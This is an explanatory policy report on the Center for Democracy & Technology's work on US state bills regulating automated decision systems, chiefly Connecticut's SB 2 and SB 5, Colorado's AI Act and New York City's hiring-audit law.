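# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology and US State AI Legislation

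## CDT and the state bills on automated decisions

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan organization based in Washington, D.C., with a second office in Brussels. It has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology since 1994. Its work includes state bills on automated decision systems. These systems are software, often using AI, that makes decisions about people or produces scores or recommendations that someone uses to make those decisions. Employers use them to sort résumés, landlords to screen tenants, and insurers to decide claims.

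CDT works on these bills through testimony, text that legislators can borrow, joint letters, and seats on official bodies. It testified on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2. In December 2022, it joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in issuing Civil Rights Standards for hiring tools, which include numbered definitions in the style of a statute. While New York City's ordinance on hiring software was still a draft, CDT and 20 other organizations wrote to the City Council, asking it to define "audit" and to protect people with disabilities. *CDT's Spotlight on State Level AI Initiatives* (2025), a February email to supporters, reported that CDT's Matt Scherer had a place on Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force.

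Scherer wrote much of what CDT has published on these bills. He was Senior Policy Counsel for Workers' Rights and Technology in January 2023, when he testified to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age* (2023). He had the same title in July 2024, when CDT published his survey of hiring bills, *Regulating Robo-Bosses* (2024), and in February and October 2025.

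### What the bills require

Under the bills, a company that builds or substantially modifies a tenant-screening program is a developer, and a landlord who uses the program on people is a deployer. Refusing someone an apartment is a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to housing, work, credit, health care, education or the like. In the Colorado and Connecticut bills, a system that makes such a decision, or plays a specified part in making one, is a high-risk AI system. California's privacy regulations and Colorado's 2026 law instead use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

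*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a survey for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, says the hardest drafting question is how large a part the software must play in a decision. A bill can cover any system that "facilitates" a decision, only one that is a "substantial factor" in it, or only one that is the "controlling factor". "Substantial factor" satisfied neither industry groups, who object that "facilitates" would cover calculators and spreadsheets, nor civil rights groups, who object that "controlling factor" would let a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the output.

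The bills usually require a pre-decision notice telling the applicant that the landlord will use an automated system, and for what purpose. If the landlord rejects the applicant, a right to explanation entitles the applicant to the main reasons and the part the system played. The bills also usually require an impact assessment, a documented review of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks. Colorado's 2024 act and Connecticut's bill also placed on developers and deployers a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The bills use this term for differential treatment or impact, caused by an AI system, that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. It overlaps with disparate impact, in which a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Rice and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how the new duty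 would fit with the older case law.

Much of the dispute is over what happens when a company doesn't comply. Most of the bills leave enforcement to the state attorney general and give affected people no right to sue, known as a private right of action. Many limit liability further. A rebuttable presumption treats a company that followed the listed steps as having taken reasonable care, unless the other side proves otherwise. An affirmative defense lets a company escape liability even when the state has shown a violation. A right to cure gives a company time to fix the problem and avoid a penalty; California's AB 2930 allowed 45 days.

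### How one template spread

The bills resemble each other because lawmakers from different states worked together on AI. Connecticut state senator James Maroney told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he planned to convene lawmakers from across the country on the subject, and more than 60 of them, from over half the states, began meeting that September. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that Maroney wrote his own bill, SB 2, with the group's help, to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which convened the meetings, counted over 200 members from more than 45 states by October 2024.

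The phrase "substantial factor" first appeared in Connecticut's SB 2, and Colorado borrowed it for its 2024 AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in May 2026 before it took effect. In May 2024, on the CDT podcast *Talking Tech with Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer On AI Governance*, Scherer said that Colorado's bill derived from Connecticut's and that California's AB 2930 was a "cousin". He complained that industry had a lot of input into the Connecticut bill while consumer and labor groups had hardly any, which left them reacting to text that others had framed. He did credit Colorado's sponsors with taking feedback from such groups seriously.

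Members of the multistate group then set out to write shared models. They promised drafts by the beginning of January 2025 and invited comment in an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The signatories included Kawasaki, Hughes, Maroney, Colorado senator Robert Rodriguez and California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, the Consumer Federation of America reports that it testified to the group on a multistate framework and warned about overbroad exemptions and affirmative defenses.

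The template fared poorly in the 2025 sessions. In an October presentation to New Mexico legislators, *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, Scherer and Grace Gedye, an AI policy analyst at Consumer Reports, counted 18 very similar multisector bills that year, largely the result of legislators copying one another across state lines. No governor had signed any of them. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted the bills differently but also found no new standalone law of this kind that year. Virginia's legislature passed such a bill, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum had also stopped coordinating the group in February, and by April Maroney was describing it as "on pause", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

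CDT's support for the template always came with reservations. In his 2024 survey, Scherer found the multisector bills sometimes ambiguous and a poor fit for employment. He preferred laws that cover both hiring software and workplace surveillance or, failing that, strong disclosure laws. He also told policymakers to reject bills with weak audit rules outright, because a law that checks for only some kinds of discrimination implies that the other kinds matter less.

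### Why existing civil rights law is not enough

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, whether or not they use software, and few people on either side dispute that. CDT objects that, in practice, people who do not know that a system judged them have no reason to suspect discrimination, and so no reason to complain or sue. On the podcast, Scherer said that workers and consumers often have "no idea" that companies are using AI in these decisions, let alone how it assesses them.

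Gedye and Scherer presented one such case in New Mexico. According to a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union, an applicant known as D.K. sought a promotion at the software company Intuit and had to take a video interview on a platform from the vendor HireVue, which transcribes speech automatically. D.K. asked for an accommodation and did not get one. Her rejection came with advice to "practice active listening". D.K. could complain because the interview took place on a screen in front of her, but applicants can't see a program rank their résumés.

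Scherer argued that strong disclosure rules, combined with the remedies already in antidiscrimination law, could address many, though not all, of the main risks. On the podcast, he said industry groups had objected that the disclosure duties went too far and that legislators should first wait to see what effect the tools have. He called this a catch-22, because without disclosure rules nobody outside the companies can see the effect.

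That argument seems right, but it supports disclosure more than it supports impact assessments or a duty of care. It also depends on the older remedies remaining effective. Charlotte Burrows chaired the EEOC when Scherer testified there in 2023. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she wrote that the Trump administration was attacking a basic civil rights protection that helps keep hiring screens tied to what the job requires. If that protection is lost, telling applicants about the software will help them less.

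### New York City's hiring law

New York City was early to require disclosure. Its Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an annual independent bias audit covering race and gender and to post the results. They must also notify applicants. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the Data & Society Research Institute investigated what a job seeker would find.

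For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to act as that job seeker. The researchers listed employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, added leading internship providers and companies already known to have posted audits, removed those too far from the city, and drew a random sample of 391. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked everything the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed, which led to two more audits.

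| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

So about 5 percent had posted an audit and 3 percent a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

Wright and colleagues stress that these figures do not give a rate of violation. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and not published the result, or posted the documents somewhere on the site where nobody finds them. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they submitted no applications. The researchers call this "null compliance", in which an outsider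 cannot tell a company that broke the law from one that the law never covered. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, so other parts of the labor market may look different.

The published audits were suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often a tool selects members of each group, and a ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign of disparate impact. Of 386 published ratios, nine were under 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues think employers may be holding back bad results, though they cannot prove it from their data. Employers have an incentive to do so because, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, a poor one on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to bring a discrimination case.

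One of the two lessons CDT draws from New York is about scope. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If two companies use the same program, the law may cover only one of them, depending on how each describes its procedure. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Scherer told the New Mexico legislators that such a standard in effect lets companies decide whether they are covered, since an employer can always call the software one factor among many while its managers defer to it. Wright and colleagues largely agreed and proposed covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer claims to use it.

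The other lesson is that weak enforcement may make it cheaper for a company to withhold a bad audit than to publish it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acts on complaints, has no power under the law to look for violations, and had received no complaints as far as the researchers knew. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

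For the reasons its authors give, the study cannot support the claim in Scherer's slides to legislators that companies "have almost totally ignored" the law. His point about enforcement has better support, some of it newer. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets a later audit by the Comptroller as a sign that the department's past reviews were not robust and may have missed legal deficiencies. The law did have some effect, since at least one employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

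### What CDT asked for in October 2025

In New Mexico Scherer warned against definitions limited to systems that "autonomously make" decisions, against exemptions for trade secrets or for any system with a human in the loop, and against leaving enforcement to one overstretched office. He also listed what CDT looks for in a bill:

- Companies should give workers and consumers direct notice of a system's purpose, its role in the decision, the types and sources of its data, and what it measures and how.
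- Impact assessments should check whether using the system will break civil rights, labor or consumer protection law.
- People should have a right to human review and to an explanation of the personal data behind the system's output and the principal reasons for it.
- Enforcement should be strong, preferably through a private right of action.
- The definition of covered systems should be broad and free of loopholes, so that companies cannot evade their duties, above all the duty to disclose.

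## Connecticut's SB 2: scope, impact assessments and enforcement

CDT submitted fourteen pages of comments and replacement wording to the Connecticut legislature's General Law Committee for its February 29, 2024 hearing on SB 2. The draft bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applied to consequential decisions in employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and criminal justice. CDT praised the bill's ambition in its *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024), but asked lawmakers to consult advocates for workers and consumers in each of these fields, even if that meant waiting until the next session. It thought the draft would make some of residents' existing civil rights, labor and consumer protections unclear and weaken others. Much of the testimony is therefore about fitting SB 2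 to older law, though CDT also asked for fuller notices and explanations, a right to opt out and a narrower exemption for company secrets.

### Which systems the bill would cover

The February draft applied to a system only if it made a consequential decision or was a "controlling factor" in making one. CDT wanted the bill to apply to any system that "makes, or assists in making," such a decision.

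CDT argued partly from consistency with civil rights laws, which generally apply whenever an impermissible factor influenced a decision, even if other factors did too. It saw no reason to hold AI to a lower standard. The comparison is loose, because civil rights cases concern how far race or sex influenced the outcome, while the "controlling factor" test concerned how far the software did. The test also determined only whether a company owed anyone notices and assessments.

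CDT's argument about evasion is better. Like other civil rights groups, it feared rubber-stamping by deployers, but it also pointed out that vendors almost always describe their products as aids to human judgment, so a developer could escape the bill with a disclaimer in its marketing.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 résumés and its screening program marks 800 of them "not recommended". A recruiter rejects all 800 at once without opening any. The vendor markets the program as decision support, and the employer's written procedure leaves the decision to the recruiter. The employer concludes that the program is not a controlling factor and that SB 2 does not apply, so it sends no notices and does no impact assessment.

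To prove the employer wrong, someone would need to know how often the recruiter overrules the program, and only the employer has that number. The applicants can't ask for it because nobody has told them about the program. The draft let the attorney general demand impact assessments and risk policies during an investigation, but a company that thought itself exempt would have written neither, and the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate. Under CDT's wording, it would not matter how often the recruiter overrules the program, because the program assisted in the decision by sorting the résumés.

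Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. In their 2025 presentation in New Mexico, Gedye and Scherer discussed a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruiting software. Workday said its tools do not make hiring decisions and its customers keep full control and human oversight. The plaintiff described applying for a job at 12:55 a.m. and receiving a rejection 55 minutes later. Few recruiters work at that hour, though a simple filter for a missing qualification could also explain the speed.

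Their evidence from health insurance is stronger. They quoted an investigation which found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials of payment without opening the patients' files. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Although a doctor signed every denial, there was practically no human review. The Cigna case is not about discrimination, and it is not evidence of how common the practice is among employers.

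At the hearing on the next year's bill, the hospital system Hartford HealthCare asked lawmakers to exempt health care organizations from the rules on consequential decisions if they had a "human in the loop" policy, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025). Cigna's process is relevant to this request because it had a human in the loop.

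The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, wrote to the committee for the same 2024 hearing as CDT, but it warned against overly broad definitions. CCIA (2024) pointed out that businesses use AI for everything from spell-checking to credit scoring. The February draft would hardly have applied to a spell-checker. CDT's proposed wording, "assists in making", might have covered one if a manager used it on a memo about whom to promote. CDT's definition had no exclusions for such tools and needed some.

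### Old and new definitions of discrimination

The draft defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which a tool materially increases the risk of "unjustified differential treatment or impact" on protected grounds. It did not define "unjustified", and CDT said that existing antidiscrimination laws don't either. A court might read the word as shorthand for existing legal tests, or as a looser or stricter standard. If the standard differed, an employer could be held to one test when software rejected an applicant and another when a manager rejected the same applicant for the same reason. CDT also disliked the implication that discrimination by a machine deserved special treatment.

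It proposed the term "unlawful discrimination" instead, meaning whatever Connecticut's human rights statute and other state antidiscrimination laws already prohibited. This would have been clearer, but it may have removed protection for people with limited proficiency in English, which the draft named as a protected ground but the main employment provision of the human rights statute does not list.

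Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also relied on existing law in opposing the 2025 version of the bill. In *Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) argued that state and federal civil rights laws already forbid any discrimination that an algorithm might cause. He objected that the bill treated innovators as guilty of hypothetical harms, and wanted the state to let companies release their products and then punish those that broke the law.

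CDT shares the premise, which is why it wanted the old definition. But Thierer also wrote that Connecticut's officials could deal with harms from AI "if they are shown to exist", and the 800 applicants in the example have no way to show harm. His argument is stronger against a new legal standard for discrimination than against a duty to disclose.

### Impact assessments

Under the February draft, a deployer would have to assess each high-risk system itself or hire someone to do it. The assessment would need to describe the system, analyze any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and record what the deployer had done about that risk. A substantial modification would require a new assessment within 90 days.

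CDT wanted an independent assessor to conduct every impact assessment. It said vendors had published misleading assessments. Some had assessed their own tools and seemed to pick the favorable data, while others had given an outside assessor only part of the data. CDT named no vendors, so the charge is hard to check. It took its remedy from a model bill by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Under this proposal, the assessor could not be anyone who had helped to develop, sell or use the tool, who worked for the developer or deployer during the assessment, or who had a material financial interest in either. The companies would have to give the assessor all their information on the tool's design, testing and performance.

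These rules would stop vendors from assessing themselves, but assessors could still want to please the clients who pay them.

CDT also complained that nothing in SB 2 would make a company fix a risk once it had found one. This overstates the problem, because the draft imposed a duty of reasonable care against known and foreseeable risks, and a deployer's risk policy had to set out how it would eliminate them. But the rebuttable presumption meant that a company could largely satisfy that duty with paperwork instead of fixing the risk. CDT proposed forbidding deployment until the company had mitigated any risk of discrimination, or any limit on accessibility, that the assessment revealed. In 2025 David McGuire of the American Civil Liberties Union's Connecticut affiliate raised the same concern with the committee.

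Nearly every selection tool carries some risk of discrimination, and CDT's text did not specify how much a company had to reduce that risk. A company could comply by making a token change, and a strict official could use the same sentence to keep almost any tool off the market.

The draft allowed a single impact assessment to cover a "comparable" set of systems, and it accepted an assessment done under another law if it was "reasonably similar" in scope and effect. In its testimony, CDT objected that the draft defined neither term and that both looked weaker than the rules for disparate impact in employment. Under those rules, a worker first shows that a selection practice has an adverse impact in a specific job at a specific employer. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A study of another job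 helps the employer only if the two jobs are substantially the same in all their major work behaviors.

A made-up example shows why the specific job matters. A retailer uses one program to screen applicants for two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each.

| Job | Men passed | Women passed | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Sales | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.60 |
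| Both together | 100 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0.84 |

For the sales job, the ratio is far below the warning line of 0.8. If the retailer assesses the two uses together, it gets 0.84 and sees no problem. A woman the program rejected for the sales job could still bring a disparate impact claim over that job alone.

But CDT asked the committee to delete both provisions on reuse, which went further than its reasoning supported. The federal rule it relied on allows borrowed evidence for jobs that are substantially the same. A chain that hires cashiers for fifty stores could reasonably object to doing more than one assessment.

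CDT's testimony did not discuss cost. Thierer argued that only the largest companies could afford to comply with SB 2, since some startups have no full-time lawyer. He quoted an analyst at a venture capital firm in support but gave no estimate of the expense. Small businesses in Connecticut were divided. A local chamber of commerce asked for an exemption, while Matthew Wallace, who runs a small company that makes training simulators, told the General Law Committee that the 2025 bill kept costs down by limiting the required tests to bias. Independent assessments for each setting would have cost more than the tests Wallace described.

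### Who enforces, and against what defenses

CDT objected to almost everything in the draft that limited a company's liability. It first criticized the rebuttable presumption, which it said would confuse courts hearing discrimination claims and suggest that discrimination by software was more acceptable. The draft was narrower than this criticism implies, because the presumption applied only when the attorney general sued under SB 2, not when a worker sued under the human rights statute. CDT's replacement sentence, which said that complying with SB 2 was no defense to a claim under any other law, would have removed any doubt about those other suits.

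Workday told the committee in 2025 that it supported the presumptions. A company has more reason to assess its system properly if doing so earns it some legal protection, but how much protection it should earn depends on how good the assessment is. CDT linked the two, calling the presumption especially damaging given the bill's weak rules on assessments and notice.

The affirmative defense was broader. By CDT's account, a company could escape liability by adopting an untested risk management framework, by offering users a feedback channel that nobody had to read, or by taking certain steps against harmful uses. CDT wanted the whole provision deleted. CCIA wanted to protect companies further by limiting liability to those that intentionally deceive or harm people or otherwise break the law. A test of intent suits these systems badly, because an employer that never checked whom its screening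 tool rejected could truthfully say it meant no harm. Disparate impact law exists partly for such cases. CCIA more reasonably asked that companies behind general-purpose AI not be held responsible for everything their users do with it, as long as the companies met their own duties under the bill.

CDT wrote of the right to cure that lawbreakers rarely escape all consequences by stopping once they are caught. The committee gave the opposing argument in its 2025 report, saying that a company should not pay a penalty if it reports a problem and promptly fixes it. Waiving the penalty is sensible for a missing notice, which the company can still send, but a later fix does nothing for an applicant who lost a job to someone else months earlier.

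CDT's final objection was to the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the bill. It said the attorney general's office was a generalist one that might become overburdened, and it preferred to involve the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities (CHRO), the state agency with expertise in antidiscrimination law. It proposed making any breach of a deployer's duties a "discriminatory practice" under the human rights statute, which would also have given individuals a right to sue. In 2025, BSA, a trade group for software companies, praised the bill for leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone.

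CDT called private suits by far the most effective way to hold companies accountable, but offered no evidence. New York City's experience is a reason to have more than one enforcer, but lawsuits, like complaints to an agency, depend on people knowing about the system. CDT's drafting was also too broad. Deployers would have had to keep old assessments for three years, so an employer that lost one would have committed a discriminatory practice.

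### Two failed bills

Maroney narrowed the 2024 bill, though Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the changes were not nearly enough for Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat. The Senate passed it on a party-line vote of 24 to 12. According to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), by CBIA, the state's main business lobby, Lamont then told reporters he would veto it, and the House let the session end on May 8 without a vote. AP's *Connecticut lawmakers adjourn session, fail to pass AI regulations* (2024) reported that Lamont opposed the bill because he feared it would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier. CDT's amendments would not have addressed either concern, and the stricter ones would probably have made both worse.

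The bill's definition changed when it returned in 2025. A later 2024 version still referred to "unjustified" treatment or impact, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used "unlawful". CDT had asked for similar wording a year earlier, though the texts alone do not show why the drafters made the change.

CDT and eight other organizations, among them Consumer Reports, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the state AFL-CIO, signed a joint statement on the 2025 bill, which the ACLU of Connecticut published. They called SB 2 "a welcome step" and asked lawmakers to keep its impact assessments and its rights to notice, explanation and human appeal. Several of their other requests matched CDT's 2024 testimony:

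- a definition that companies could not evade by having a human rubber-stamp decisions
- a duty to mitigate the discrimination that an assessment uncovered
- an end to overbroad presumptions and affirmative defenses
- enforcement by the CHRO and by private suits

The coalition also wanted a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, tests of whether the systems were valid, and a role for local prosecutors. It did not mention independent assessors or the right to cure. Nine groups had to agree on the text, so the omission does not mean CDT had dropped either issue.

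The Senate instead removed the ban on algorithmic discrimination before passing the bill, as reported in News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for it but said it had "a glaring hole". Even this version did not satisfy Lamont, who thought existing laws were adequate. News 12 Connecticut's *Thousands of bills didn't pass this year* quoted his worry about a "patchwork quilt" of state rules, with Connecticut's among the strictest. After he threatened another veto, the House dropped the bill.

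### The 2026 Act

Connecticut finally passed SB 5, now Public Act 26-15. The legislature approved it on May 1, 2026, and Lamont signed it on May 27, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Most of the act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), deals with subjects other than automated decisions, such as companion chatbots and children's use of social media. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment, so they don't cover housing or lending decisions.

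| Subject | CDT's request in 2024 | SB 5's employment sections |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | Any that make or assist in making a decision | Those whose output is a "substantial factor" |
| Discrimination | Rely on existing state law | Amend the existing human rights statute |
| Impact assessment | Independent and specific to the setting | None |
| Risks found | No deployment until mitigated | No duty to mitigate |
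| Presumption and affirmative defense | Delete both | Neither |
| Right to cure | Delete | 60 days, at the attorney general's choice, for violations through 2027 |
| Enforcement | Add the CHRO and private suits | Attorney general alone for the notice rules |

The largest gap is over assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes the employment rules as "a heads-up, not an audit". The Act does encourage testing through its change to the human rights statute. An employer facing a discrimination complaint under the statute's main employment provision can no longer defend itself by citing its use of an automated tool. However, the CHRO or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. In March, the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee had called such testing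 a defense in its explanation of the bill (*Joint Favorable Report*, 2026). Under the weaker enacted wording, good tests are evidence in the employer's favor but don't decide the case.

In 2024, CDT recommended building on existing civil rights law. Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, urged roughly the same approach in 2025, telling the committee to strengthen existing regulations rather than create new ones. The Act's resemblance to CDT's testimony is therefore not evidence that CDT was responsible for it.

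The rule on defenses took effect on October 1, 2026, but employers' duty to give notice begins a year later. The right to cure covers only violations up to the end of 2027, so it will apply to the notice rules for three months.

The recruiter who rejects 800 people unread would probably fall within the Act. A score or recommendation counts as a substantial factor if it "meaningfully alters the outcome", and here it nearly determined the outcome. The Act also addresses industry's complaint about trivial tools by excluding spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers that do not materially influence a decision. But the employer still decides first whether the law applies, and if it wrongly decides that the law does not, it sends no notice, so the circular problem that CDT described in 2024 remains. SEIU 32BJ, a service workers' union, had asked for a private right of action, but the Act rules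 one out for the notice provisions. An applicant who learned of the screener some other way could not sue over the missing notice but could still file a discrimination complaint under the human rights statute, and the employer could not defend itself by blaming the program.

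## Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

On May 17, 2024, nine days after Connecticut's House let SB 2 die, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a bill based on the same template. It was the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, and it never took effect. The legislature postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

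### What the 2024 Act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. It defined that phrase broadly, counting any output that assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. This is close to the wording CDT had requested in Connecticut, "makes, or assists in making." The program that marks 800 résumés "not recommended" would have been covered, regardless of what the employer's written procedure said about the recruiter's role.

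The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on protected grounds, which tied the term to existing law a year before Connecticut's bill did. The definition excluded the use of AI to test a company's own system for bias, or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The act would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. They would have had to give deployers information on a system's training data, its limits and how they had tested it for bias. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

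A landlord using a tenant-screening program would have owed the same reasonable care. The landlord would also have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, repeated at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Before the decision, the landlord would have had to notify applicants directly. After a rejection, the landlord would have had to give the principal reasons, the screening program's part in the decision, and the type and source of the data. The applicant could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human where technically feasible.

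Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the risk program and the impact assessment if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and shared any suitable assessment that the developer supplied. They would still have had to use reasonable care and provide notices and explanations.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the Act. It gave companies a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. It also gave them an affirmative defense if they found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework.

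CDT had opposed all three kinds of provision in Connecticut. Colorado's affirmative defense was stricter than the one CDT described there, because opening a feedback channel would not have been enough to qualify for it. Like the presumption in Connecticut's draft, Colorado's presumption and defense would have applied only in lawsuits brought by the attorney general.

### Why CDT welcomed it

CDT urged Polis to sign the bill. In a joint statement that Consumer Reports published after it passed, Scherer called the bill "much-needed baseline legislation" and praised the sponsors for taking outside views seriously.

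Labor and consumer groups opposed the bill's original version, according to *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a set of slides that a coalition including CDT later prepared for a state task force. The slides give trade secrets as an example of what changed. The original version let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", which the groups treated as a red line. The final text protected only trade secrets and required companies to tell people when they withheld something.

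CDT cared most about the Act's broad scope. Scherer (2024) told the task force in *Transparency and Accountability in AI-Driven Decisions* that companies would have to disclose any system that could alter a decision, which would help Colorado avoid New York City's problem. He was also concerned about enforcement, where the Act was much weaker.

### The December 2024 letter and the task force

House Speaker Julie McCluskie appointed Scherer to the task force in August 2024, giving him the seat for a national nonprofit working on technology, policy and civil rights (McCluskie, 2024). The 26 members also included Gedye of Consumer Reports and representatives of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet.

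While the task force was meeting, CDT and 12 other organizations wrote an open letter to Colorado's policymakers. EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, dates it to December 10. The text, which the Consumer Federation of America posted, asked policymakers to keep the broad scope, the notices, the impact assessments, the rights to explanation and human appeal, and the attorney general's power to make rules. It also asked for several changes:

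- a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems
- notices that tell people what a system measures and how, and explanations they can act on
- assessments that check whether a system is valid and whether it might break labor, consumer protection or other laws
- fewer exemptions, and an end to overbroad presumptions and defenses
- lawsuits by consumers and local district attorneys

In arguing for a ban, the coalition said that American law forbids discrimination however much care a company takes to avoid it, so a duty of care would hold software to a laxer standard. The slides added that the Supreme Court had rejected any requirement of intent 50 years earlier, which is true of disparate impact claims but not of claims that an employer deliberately treated someone worse. The Act also left existing civil rights claims in place. If a lender had tested its model carefully and the model still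 rejected one group far more often without justification, the attorney general might have lost a case under the Act, but a rejected borrower could still have sued under the older law. A ban would mainly have given the state a stronger case of its own.

The coalition was more flexible on the right to cure than CDT had been in Connecticut. It proposed keeping the protection for inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

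The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) mentioned a handful of minor changes with apparent consensus but did not name them. It recorded firm disagreement on the definition of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, the right to cure, trade secrets, appeals and the scope of the attorney general's rulemaking. These issues largely determine whether a company has obligations under the act and what happens if it doesn't meet them.

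### The case against the Act

CDT published an FAQ to answer the Act's critics. According to a summary on the website Longterm Wiki, the FAQ dealt with trade secrets, the fragmentation of state law and the fear that companies would stop deploying AI in Colorado. CDT also helped write Consumer Reports' brief for legislators, *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025), which answered complaints about cost.

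Attorney General Phil Weiser told a state senate committee that impact assessments were "costly" and suggested leaving them to developers, while deployers might only have to disclose their use of AI (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). He said that many organizations that might adopt AI were unprepared to do the assessments, and that policing all these organizations would be a massive challenge for his office.

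The brief replied that developers had to supply everything deployers needed to comply, and that small businesses were exempt from assessments. These provisions would have reduced the work, but a vendor's documents could not supply the job-specific evidence that CDT had wanted in Connecticut, and someone would have had to pay for that evidence. Weiser's alternative was cheaper because it did not require it. Neither he nor the brief estimated the cost.

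The brief listed the attorney general's exclusive enforcement power and the affirmative defense among the features that kept burdens low. It still recommended that Colorado remove the rebuttable presumption, but it no longer called for a ban on discriminatory systems, and it described more funding for the attorney general as an acceptable alternative to private lawsuits.

CDT had the better argument on trade secrets. It noted in its FAQ that the Act did not require companies to publish source code, training data or intellectual property, and the text exempted trade secrets outright. Industry members of the task force still worried about competitors and foreign adversaries, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. Their worry applied better to the coalition's proposed amendments, which would have put a description of each system's logic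 and key parameters on a public web page. The coalition answered that vendors already give prospective customers this kind of information, but vendors can make customers promise confidentiality and cannot do the same with website readers.

Polis had raised the patchwork problem when he signed the bill and urged Congress to set a uniform national framework, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*. The December letter was more hopeful, suggesting that other states would use Colorado's law as a model. That would have given companies similar rules across states. But none of the similar bills that Scherer and Gedye counted in 2025 became law, which left Colorado on its own and made the patchwork objection stronger than it had been in 2024.

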